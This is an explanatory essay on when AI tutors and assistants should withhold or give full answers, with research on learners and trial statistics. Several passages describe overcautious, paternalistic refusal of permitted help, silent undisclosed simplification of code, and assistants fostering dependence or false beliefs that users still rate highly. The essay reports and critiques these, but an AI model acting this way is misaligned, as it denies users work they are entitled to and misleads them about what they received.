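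Users can easily miss a simplification that the assistant doesn't mention. If a user asks for a program that averages a file of marks, an assistant that takes them for a beginner might leave out the code for blank entries to keep the program short. Unless it says so, the user will think the program is complete, and have no chance to object, until it fails on a pupil who missed a test. Using plainer words for the same facts doesn't cause this problem, because the user can still make every choice.

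A lesson that comes after the corrected line may be tiresome, but the engineer can stop reading. If the lesson comes first and the user has to answer a question before getting the line, the assistant has imposed a requirement. Giving the whole line is paternalistic only if the user wanted to do the work. A learner who asks for a hint and gets `range(1, 11)` loses the chance to work it out. But if the assistant gave the whole line only because its training rewarded complete answers, that was over-helping rather than paternalism.

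Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as allowing interference only when the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. The usual example, from John Stuart Mill, is someone about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop them to find out whether they know about the damage, and let them go on if they do. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even if they know. For the loop, a soft paternalist could hold back the line for one message to check that the student knows copying it may hurt them in the exam. A hard paternalist could keep refusing after the student confirmed that they knew.

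It also matters whether the assistant overrides the user's goal or only their way of pursuing it. The exam student wants to pass, and copying is a bad way to do that, so holding back at least serves the student's own goal. The engineer doesn't want to learn Python, so refusing to give them the line of code would mean deciding that they should want to, which is much harder to defend.

### Arguments for holding back

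An assistant can correct a user's mistaken beliefs about learning and still leave the decision to them. The most common argument against giving users a say is that they misjudge what helps them learn. The pupils with the unrestricted chatbot, for example, wrongly thought they had learned as much as the others. The assistant can tell such users that people who copy solutions tend to do worse on their own afterwards. A user can also lack a skill without lacking judgement. A first-week programmer may be a forty-year-old who runs a business and knows exactly why they want the loop.

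A second argument appeals to autonomy itself. Mill thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up their freedom to choose. The stakes are much lower with an AI assistant, but someone who can write their own loops depends on it less than someone who can't, so withholding the answer now may leave them freer later.

That argument is weaker than it seems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control over their life. Most people can't navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, and they are no worse off for it. In the researchers' view, the loss matters when the person needs the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their own values. So an engineer loses almost nothing by never learning how `range` counts, while a student who wants to become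 a programmer loses something they care about.

Schools and parents may also have the authority to decide what help a child gets. Mill put the burden of proof on those who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, but for a child he put it on those who object to interference. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first version of its published rules for its models, gives the example of a developer who sets up the model as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grader and instructs it to give hints and not the answer. Those instructions take precedence over the pupil's requests.

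Teachers often don't restrict the help an AI gives their pupils, even when they can. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined instructions that school teachers wrote for an AI their pupils would use. Only 29.8% contained any explicit restriction on the AI, and 19.6% told it not to give direct answers. The teachers knew that the system already set the AI up as a tutor, so some may have thought a restriction unnecessary.

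But a school's authority covers only its own tool. A general chatbot given starter code with gaps in it has no instructions from a teacher and can only guess what one would want. Restrictions on one tool are also easy to get around. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a question-asking tutor that its author, a physics lecturer, built for a course of about fifteen students. The tutor was excellent for students willing to engage with it but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could open an unrestricted model in another browser tab.

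The strongest reason for an assistant to withhold an answer is that the user asked it to. Someone who writes "don't give me the answer, even if I beg" has consented, so refusing them later is not paternalism in Dworkin's sense. But if the same person writes "OK, just tell me" twenty minutes later, they may be giving in to the temptation they foresaw, or they may have found the hints useless or run out of time. People can withdraw consent, and an assistant can't tell these cases apart. It would do better to agree with the user at the start on how to handle such requests, for instance by giving one more hint after the first and the answer after the second.

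### Arguments for giving what the user asked for

Adults are entitled to decide what to learn. On a view that goes back to Kant, overriding an adult's decision for their own benefit fails to respect them as someone who can reason, however good the result. Pope, a legal scholar, lists two related objections to hard paternalism, that people are the best judges of their own interests and that they develop by making choices. An assistant that always decides when a learner gets a hint deprives them of practice in making that decision.

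Respect for choice does not settle every case. An introduction to an older essay by Dworkin, *Paternalism*, explains that the argument that interference usually does more harm than good creates only a presumption against it. People also accept some limits in advance. Someone who knows they tend to ignore distant risks might agree to a law that makes them wear a seat belt, and a learner might agree to a tutor that makes them try first. But an assistant can ask the learner, so it has little need to guess what they would have agreed to.

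A more practical objection is that the assistant may be wrong about the user. But giving the answer also relies on a guess, that the user only wants the task finished. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who proposed steering people's choices without removing any options, argue that any way of presenting choices will favour some of them. This also applies to an assistant's first reply. So the risk of error is a better reason to make the first reply easy to change than to always give the full answer.

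People also resent being talked down to. The low-scoring Korean pupils who kept getting guidance when they wanted an answer showed far more annoyance than their classmates. But this resentment seems to come from having no way out of the guidance, or from its tone, and many learners say they want hints.

### What users say they want and what they choose

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* surveyed 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese secondary schools about AI tutors for mathematics. Asked what a tutor should do when they are stuck, 65.6% chose hints that would let them keep thinking, and 3.0% chose being told the correct answer. Answering in their own words, more than half said that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

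Most pupils did not mind the tutor offering help before they asked. If it could detect that they were stuck, 52.4% wanted small hints that grew stronger as needed, 24.2% wanted help only on request, and 20.3% welcomed reminders or help unasked. Most (73.7%) wanted it to step in when they were stuck partway through a problem, but only 23.0% wanted it to do so when they were distracted. Many already had their own ways of dealing with distraction, such as taking a break or listening to music.

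They were more particular about what the tutor could observe:

| What the tutor could use | Pupils willing |
|---|---|
| The steps in their solution | 74.5% |
| The kinds of mistake they often make | 73.0% |
| How long they have been stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |

Another 8.5% would share none of these. The pupils were more willing to share data about their work than data about themselves, which fits the earlier advice to estimate a user's skill from what they do on the task. But the survey asked about an imagined tutor. The pupils' own teachers had also invited them to take part, so some may have given the answers they thought a good student should give.

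Students behave differently when they can get the answer with one click. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, studied 885 students in a first programming course at a university in the Australasian region. For one weekly lab, the students wrote one short function in C and corrected two others with help from a chatbot that explained concepts and syntax but would not write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button, which lifted the restriction and showed the full code with an explanation.

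Half the students pressed it for at least one task, and 14% pressed it for all three. Those who pressed it every time averaged 66 in the supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. Students in the lowest quarter of exam scores were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press it for all three tasks.

One of the broken functions had a loop that started one place too early, similar to the bug in the running example. Only 17% of students asked for the solution to that task, compared with 39% and 38% for the other two. If everyone attempted all three tasks, students left the restriction in place about two-thirds of the time.

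Some students pressed the button to check their work, and others because they were stuck after several tries or short of time. One student knew how to fix the first two functions but not how to keep an index within bounds, so they looked up only the third. Another admitted to getting lazy, and a third student asked the researchers not to offer the option. Some who never pressed the button thought it would feel like cheating, even though the course openly allowed it.

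Hou and colleagues, who built the contingent tutor CoMeT, overstate this study's support for the claim that students go elsewhere when a tutor only asks questions. Kapoor's chatbot gave explanations as well as questions, and the design pushed students towards the button. The instructions for the first task told them to ask the chatbot for the code, which it refused to write. The restricted chatbot didn't receive the problem description, while the version behind the button did, so some students may have wanted a better-informed answer more than a complete one. The lab was worth very little and lasted a week, so students could have gone to ChatGPT instead. The study doesn't show whether pressing the button reduced anyone's learning, because weaker students may have needed it more.

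*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey that found a similar split among college students in science and engineering, with 54% using AI to support their own reasoning and 46% using it as a shortcut to answers. Students evidently want both kinds of help at different times, and the same student may want both in one evening.

Users' approval doesn't settle how much an assistant should do for them, either. Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to let the AI make their moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These cases clustered in subjects such as relationships and health. In some, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages that users seem to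 have sent word for word, and a few users later said things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted on the AI's words or adopted its judgements, often with signs of regret. But it was above average when users had taken on false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

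The people who left ratings were not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the pattern may reflect a real wish to defer, which they don't regard as harmful in itself. Their cases are very different from help with a Python loop, where the user gives up some practice but no moral judgement. Still, users can like a reply they later regret, so a developer who adjusts the amount of help by ratings alone could end up giving too much.

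Training may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour. A preference model, which is trained to score replies as people would, then chose the best reply to each prompt. The chosen replies were about as likely as the average reply to weaken the user's judgement, so the preference model's scores neither encouraged the problem much nor discouraged it.

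### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic introduced the current version of its document in *Claude's new constitution*. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, calls reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. It treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

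Several of the four policies appear in the document's list of faults. Claude should not give a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why, be condescending about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions, or lecture when nobody asked for ethical guidance. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then do it the user's way. If it declines part of a task, it should make that clear, though it need not always give its reasons. For the engineer, this suggests giving the corrected line and perhaps a remark. The exam student's case is harder, because the student has said they want both to pass and to have the solution, and the document leaves Claude to weigh the two.

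OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new text also explains how a model should use conversations and stored memories to understand what the user wants. Developers direct their own applications within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the work within limits set by the developer, so a school can still set up a tutor that withholds answers.

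Anthropic and OpenAI agree on most of this. Both give weight to the user's long-term interests and right to decide, and neither treats withholding the answer as the normal way to help. Anthropic's text is more specific about condescension and when reliance is acceptable, while OpenAI's gives each application's developer more explicit control.

It is less clear how either document applies to difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little guidance on harder ones. OpenAI has said that its current models do not fully reflect the update, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may fall short of their text.

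Study modes leave more of the decision to the user. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic and Google introduced similar settings for Claude and Gemini the same year. With the setting on, the chatbot guides the user through the work with questions and hints. The user consents to this restriction by turning the setting on, so it isn't paternalistic, and they can turn the setting off again.

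The people who would benefit most from the restriction may never turn it on. Many learners are bad at asking for the right help, and the pupils in Tennessee seldom used a tutor that they had to open themselves. Pension schemes have a similar problem, which employers reduce by enrolling staff automatically and letting them opt out. Kapoor's lab took the same approach, with the restriction on from the start. That seems the better arrangement for a course, but in a general chatbot it would make the engineer and everyone else with a job to finish take an extra step for the sake of a minority who want to study.

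### How an assistant can share the decision

Most objections to holding back help lose their force if the user knows about it and can get the full help by asking. When the assistant gives the exam student a hint, it can add, "I've left the fix out because you have an exam on Friday. Say so if you'd rather have it." The assistant has then pointed out a fact the student may have overlooked, which is as far as a soft paternalist would go. If the student asks for the fix, the assistant should write it without a second warning.

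OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* supports this kind of openness more generally, on the grounds that people need to understand how and why an AI is treating them as it does so that they can question it. Likewise, when a simplified answer includes the note "this version doesn't handle blank marks", the user can decide whether that matters, and a beginner loses nothing by reading it.

In the CoMeT study, Hou and colleagues told all three tutors never to describe their own style of help or explain why they were replying as they did. That was sensible in an experiment, where an explanation could have affected the results, but it means the study didn't test how learners react when a tutor is open about its method. The researchers also had the tutors label anything beyond the task as optional, because a beginner who can't tell an extra idea from a correction will assume that they did something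 wrong. An assistant that adds a lesson on loops would do well to label it optional too, and put it last.

Users should also be able to see and correct what the assistant has assumed about them. Some tutoring systems let students inspect the system's model of what they know, called an open learner model, and some versions let students challenge it. A tutor might show a bar for each skill that fills as its estimate of that skill rises. The dashboard that showed a chatbot's guesses about its users was similar, but it displayed traits such as age and income, which have little to do with the help anyone needs. In the loop example, telling the engineer "I've assumed you're new to Python" is more useful than either, because the engineer can understand it at once and reply "no, only new to `range`".

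The assistant then has to decide how far to believe the correction. It can treat the correction as evidence, as it would an answer to an exercise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant estimates a 0.30 chance that the user has the `range` skill, that 90% of people who have the skill would say so, and that 40% of people who lack it would say the same. If the user claims the skill, the estimate rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28), or about 0.49. If they also answer a question that only one in twenty people without the skill would guess correctly, it rises to about 0.95. A claim alone should therefore change the estimate without settling it.

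The assistant can change how much it helps when the user asks, before it changes its estimate of the user. If the engineer says they don't need an explanation, the assistant should stop explaining even if its estimate is still 0.49, since the worst result is that they ask again. It can keep its doubts in mind for the next time something goes wrong.

Children need separate treatment because the presumption in favour of a person's own choice is weaker for them and because a parent or school can legitimately set the rules. The company's own rules may also differ by age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), for example, record an August update to the Model Spec on how its models should relate to teenagers. But an assistant often doesn't know a user's age, and neither poor spelling nor a beginner's mistake is good evidence of it. Unless the account, the school's settings or the user indicates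 a child, it is safer to assume that someone who writes "my loop print 9 number" is an adult. Even with a child, the assistant can be open about the rule. Saying "Your teacher has set this up to give hints" also tells the pupil whom to ask if the hints don't work.

Assessed coursework is different because the grade also matters to classmates and to anyone who later relies on it. If a user says the work is graded and the course forbids AI, an assistant that declines to write it has a reason other than the user's good. The refusal then doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, so it isn't paternalistic. If the user doesn't say this, the assistant can only infer it from clues. It can offer a hint first, mention that the course may have rules about AI, and give the solution if the user still wants it.

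That leaves much of the protection to the course itself. The physics lecturer whose students could always open another tab concluded that a ban on AI outside class cannot be enforced. The lecturer's course instead lets students use AI to produce their work, then has each of them defend it in a one-to-one conversation with a physicist.

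## Testing whether the help works for weaker users

A one-to-one conversation about a student's work shows what the student can do without the AI. To find out whether an assistant's help suits weak users, a developer needs this evidence from many people, and a comparison with what would have happened without the assistant. Few studies provide both. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and found strong causal evidence in only 20. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of American school pupils, and together they provided little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students.

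### What to measure, and when

The right measure depends on what the user wanted. If the engineer only needed a working loop, a fair test checks whether it now prints 1 to 10 and how many minutes and messages that took. If the learner wanted to learn to write loops, the test is whether they can write a new one without the assistant, such as a loop that prints the even numbers from 2 to 20. This test works better a week later, because people can repeat a line they have just seen without having learned the rule.

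*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in British schools that illustrates how much the timing matters. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform either showed a pre-written hint or opened a chat with a tutor. In some chats the tutor was a qualified teacher working alone. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. Pupils then tried the same question again. The last column shows how they did on the first question of the next topic, before any help with it.

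| Help after a mistake | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Teacher alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM supervised by a teacher | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, a chat with a teacher was 26 points more effective than a hint. On the next topic, the advantage was less than 5 points. A developer who looked only at the second attempt would greatly overestimate how much pupils had learned from the chat. Even the later question is a limited test, since it came next in the same sequence of lessons and each pupil switched between the two kinds of tutor. The LearnLM team acknowledges that the trial can't show the effects of either kind over months.

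Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for a test, because users can overrate what they have learned, as pupils did with GPT Base. The ratings also depend on who responds. Only 27 pupils in the LearnLM trial completed the final survey, and those who had given up on the tutor may have been the least likely to respond.

The comparison group should get what weak users would otherwise have had. For many that is now a general chatbot, so doing better than a textbook is no longer enough. The comparison also determines what the result means. The LearnLM trial compared a teacher using AI with a teacher working alone, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a struggling pupil if no teacher had stepped in. That supervision may have mattered a great deal, since teachers changed about a quarter of the model's messages, most often to adjust the pace before its questions exasperated the pupil.

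To learn about weak users, researchers have to measure knowledge before anyone gets help. Myung and colleagues grouped their pupils by a later essay, a problem they could have avoided with a short pretest on the topic. A school grade or a parent's education is a worse measure than a pretest, because it is a poor guide to whether someone knows where `range` stops.

Finally, researchers should record who used the help and how. They should still compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not, because people who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't. The records help explain the result, as in the Maryland trial below.

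### How many people the test needs

If researchers randomly assign half of N people to one version of an assistant and half to another, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error, a measure of how much it varies by chance, of about 2/√N standard deviations (SD). Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and count an effect as detected if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD therefore takes (2 × 2.8 / 0.2)², or about 784 people.

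Showing that the help does more for weak users than for strong ones takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The effect in each half of the sample, which has only N/2 people, has a standard error of 2.83/√N. The gap between the two effects contains the chance error of both, so its standard error is 4/√N. Detecting a gap of 0.2 SD therefore takes (4 × 2.8 / 0.2)², or 3,136 people.

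| What the trial should detect | People needed in all |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.2 SD on everyone | 784 |
| An effect of 0.2 SD on the weaker half | 1,568 |
| A gap of 0.2 SD between the effects on the two halves | 3,136 |
| An effect of 0.06 SD on everyone | about 8,700 |
| An effect of 0.2 SD on those who use the help, if 15% do | about 34,800 |

The last two rows are more realistic than they may seem. Oreopoulos and Low found an effect of 0.06 SD for a year with Khan Academy and its AI tutor. When only 15% of people use the help, an effect of 0.2 SD on them averages 0.03 SD over everyone offered it.

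A good pretest can reduce the number of people needed. If pretest scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them roughly halves the number, to about 400 for the first row and 1,600 for the third. Researchers also lose information when they split people into two halves. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with prior knowledge, using each person's actual pretest score instead reduces the third row's 3,136 to about 2,000 before any other adjustment.

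Assigning whole classes instead of individual students makes a trial less precise, because students in a class share a teacher and tend to resemble each other. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) assigned 48 classrooms with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Judging by the width of the published interval around its main result, the trial was about as precise as one that assigned 290 students individually.

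Most trials of AI help are too small to support claims about weak users. Only 74 of the pupils in the LearnLM trial had chats with tutors. Even the 5.5-point advantage of supervised LearnLM over teachers alone has an interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the team puts the chance that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. In a discussion on Eedi's newsletter, one reader took this to mean that a substantial gain was likely and a small loss unlikely. That seems fair for pupils in general, but there is no comparable evidence for the weakest pupils.

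### A larger trial with beginners

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, came much closer to a sound test. They ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. Everyone had the same chatbot, which generally withheld answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, a program estimated each student's skill from their attempts, code edits and chatbot conversations, then chose the difficulty of the next problem. The trial therefore tested the effect of adapting the problems rather than the help.

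The final exam was on paper, in person and without devices. The researchers excluded 277 students, including people who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, leaving 770 in the analysis. The proportions excluded from the two groups were similar. Students given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 56th percentile.

The gains seemed to go to the weaker students, on two different meanings of "weak":

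| Group | Gain from adaptive problems | Chance of a gain this large if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Python beginners, by their own account | 0.215 SD | 1 in 100 |
| Students with some Python | 0.008 SD | 94 in 100 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD | 4 or 5 in 100 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD | 75 in 100 |

This table doesn't establish that adaptive problems help only beginners, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another doesn't show that the two effects differ. Working back from the published figures, the gap between beginners and the rest is 0.207 SD with a standard error of about 0.14, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13 times in 100. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the two kinds of school more than a third of the time. Chung and colleagues also tested the gaps directly and describe the results as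 consistent with the table. The evidence favours a larger gain for beginners but doesn't settle the question, as expected from a trial with a quarter of the 3,136 people.

The sample also limits how far the result applies to weak students elsewhere. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that the students had volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their college applications, and that many were highly motivated. A beginner in that group may have little in common with a pupil who is behind and doesn't want to be in class.

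Students given adaptive problems also practised about three minutes longer per problem. Chung and colleagues estimate that the extra time and attempts account for nearly all the gain, though they caution that students chose how much to work. If well-chosen problems keep beginners working, that is a real benefit, but it is still unclear whether the problems taught them more per minute.

### A tutor that few students opened

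The largest university trial found that access to an AI tutor harmed students, and harmed a disadvantaged group most. The University of Maryland built a study assistant on GPT-4o that answered questions from each course's own materials. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it before the university gave it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues published the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The trial covered 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses.

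In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower, which would move an average student from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, but the evidence for it was weaker. Students with access also took part 0.90 SD less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments. Grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for the others.

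Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, disputes the paper's main claims in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). He notes that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. The assistant also didn't usually act as a tutor. Instructors could switch on a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had it on at the end of term.

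Arithmetic supports the objection. If access lowered grades only through the 15% of students who used the assistant, each would have had to lose about 2.5 SD (0.37 / 0.15), enough to take an average student to about the 1st percentile. For participation, the loss would have been 6 SD per user, which is absurd. Most of the difference must therefore have come from something other than students' use of the assistant. With only 15 instructors in each group, those who got the assistant may by chance have graded more strictly or set fewer online activities. Having the assistant may also have changed how they ran their courses, which would be an effect of offering it but not of the help it gave.

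Liu's team anticipates part of this. As Bartanen quotes them, they say the findings concern the assistant as set up in the study and don't establish the effects of more guided tutoring. They also say readers must consider the wider use of AI at the university, where students without the assistant could use other chatbots. Those points narrow the claim, but they don't explain how a tool that so few people used could lower average grades this much.

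The evidence on first-generation students is weaker still, because comparing effects between two subgroups takes far more data than estimating the main result. The paper describes the evidence of differing effects as generally limited. First-generation status also doesn't measure how much chemistry a student knows. The usage records are more informative. Students with the lowest school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, and 73.8% of all requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. An assistant that expected weak students to submit attempts for checking would have had few to check.

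Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is holding off on a wider release of the tool. Whatever the tool's effect on grades, that decision is reasonable because 85% of students ignored it.

In the same month, Liu released a contrasting study of about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Their teachers could assign problems on Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that chats, draws on a whiteboard and speaks several languages, and were encouraged to use it with struggling students. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay reports that half the students used it that much, far more than the 5% or so who usually use educational software as intended.

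But the Arizona students or their teachers chose whether they used Goblins, so those who used it regularly may have been keener on mathematics to begin with. The Maryland trial assigned access at random, but hardly anyone used the tool. Accelerate, the research organisation that commissioned the Arizona study, hopes to fund a randomised trial. If it takes place, teachers should assign the work again, since that may be why the Arizona students did it.

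### Whether stronger students gain more

*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, by Gurung, Gao and colleagues, cites an older meta-analysis by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, which found that tutoring systems helped lower-performing students less than higher-performing ones. Gurung's team suggests that weaker students may need things the software can't provide, such as motivation and someone to hold them to account.

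The Sierra Leone trial found the same pattern with a modern chatbot. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that asks questions and gives hints, in half their mathematics lessons, with students working in pairs. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests before and after the trial. Attendance records show that 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours. Students in the Gemini classes scored on average 0.258 SD higher than those in the other classes.

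The effect was larger by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD of starting skill. If that trend was linear, students one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD and those one SD below gained about 0.06. *Teaching with Gemini* says that the tool helped strong students most and suggests that poor reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation were likely barriers. A weak reader may get little from a tutor that teaches mostly in text, even if it chooses its hints carefully.

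The Sierra Leone result seems to contradict the Taipei trial, where beginners gained most, but the two trials compared different things. In Sierra Leone the alternative to the chatbot was an ordinary lesson, and students had to read and write to the chatbot to benefit. In Taipei both groups had the chatbot, and they differed in whether beginners got problems of a suitable difficulty. A fixed sequence of problems may work well enough for experienced students but not for beginners. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has run both comparisons on the same students.

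The reports also convert their results into extra schooling, but the conversions are hard to compare. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months, Accelerate equates 0.11 SD with about three months, and the Sierra Leone team equates 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years. At these rates, 0.1 SD could equal anything from under three months to nearly eight. Chung told The Hechinger Report that her team's conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The gain in standard deviations for weak users, with its interval, is more useful for deciding whether the help works for them.

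If software does less for weak students, human tutors could make up the difference. Gurung and colleagues tested this at one American middle school with 635 students in grades 5 to 8 who practised mathematics on IXL, an adaptive platform. In the autumn, the students used the software alone. In the spring, university students also tutored them by video twice a week. Tutors came to check on students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, and spent about seven and a half minutes a session with each. The other students could call a tutor when they wanted one, and got between one and three minutes.

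After the tutors joined, students near the median improved on a standard test by an extra 61% of the growth normally expected for their grade. The students whom tutors visited unasked improved by a further 75%, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Right at the median, where the two groups were most alike, their gains did not clearly differ. The claim that visits helped more the further a student was below the median rests on an estimate that chance could easily produce (p = 0.247).

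Another weakness is that the study had no group that carried on without tutors in the spring, so it compares each student's growth in two halves of the year. The winter test ended the first half and began the second, so a group that happened to do badly on it would show poor growth before the tutors arrived and good growth afterwards, even if the tutors did nothing. The standard test results also conflict with the records from IXL, the platform, where students above the median picked up more new skills than those below it. Gurung and colleagues report that in an earlier study, also not randomised, human tutors raised state test scores by an extra 0.15 SD for students one standard deviation below average.

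*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* summarises a research brief which concludes that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement. Assigning human tutors by need is still worth testing further, because it puts limited human time where the software seems weakest.

### What simulated students and benchmarks can replace

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers often test an assistant on simulated students or on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule. Some questions about weak users can be answered without people. Anyone can send a model the same question in fluent English and in the wording of the loop message, then check whether both answers are correct and complete, as Xu and colleagues did with health questions. The TutorMoments benchmark uses moments from real lessons to test whether a tutor gives away the answer too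 soon. Thousands of such comparisons cost little to run, so small differences between groups of users are easy to detect.

Simulation is also useful for rejecting bad rules before they are used with students. Chung and colleagues set their program's parameters from a pilot with real students, and they ran simulations of the program as well as the trial in schools. But a simulated student learns the way its designer assumed, and in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations, changing that assumption made a promising remedy useless. Only data from real learners can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

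Simulated students are least realistic in how willingly they cooperate. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) scored 9,490 tutoring chats on how much the tutor guided the student, and how far the student went along by answering its questions or trying the next step it suggested. The chats came from nine collections, four of them benchmarks and five from chatbots that real students used. Real students went along with the guidance much less than those in the benchmarks. They often ignored the tutor's question and asked for something else, since being rude to a chatbot has no social consequences.

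Simulated students who always reply are an especially poor test of help for weak users, who may be the quickest to type "just fix it". A tutor that asks three questions will score well with a simulated student who answers all three, but a real student may give up at the first. Running thousands more simulations won't correct this, because it only makes the result more precise for students who always reply.

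Neagu and colleagues add that ignoring the guidance isn't always bad, because the student may have had a different goal. If the engineer skips a question about `range` and asks again for the line of code, that would count as poor uptake, though the only mistake was the assistant's guess about what the engineer wanted. A benchmark could include users like that and score whether the assistant changes course. It still couldn't test whether the learner who answered the questions can write a loop a week later.
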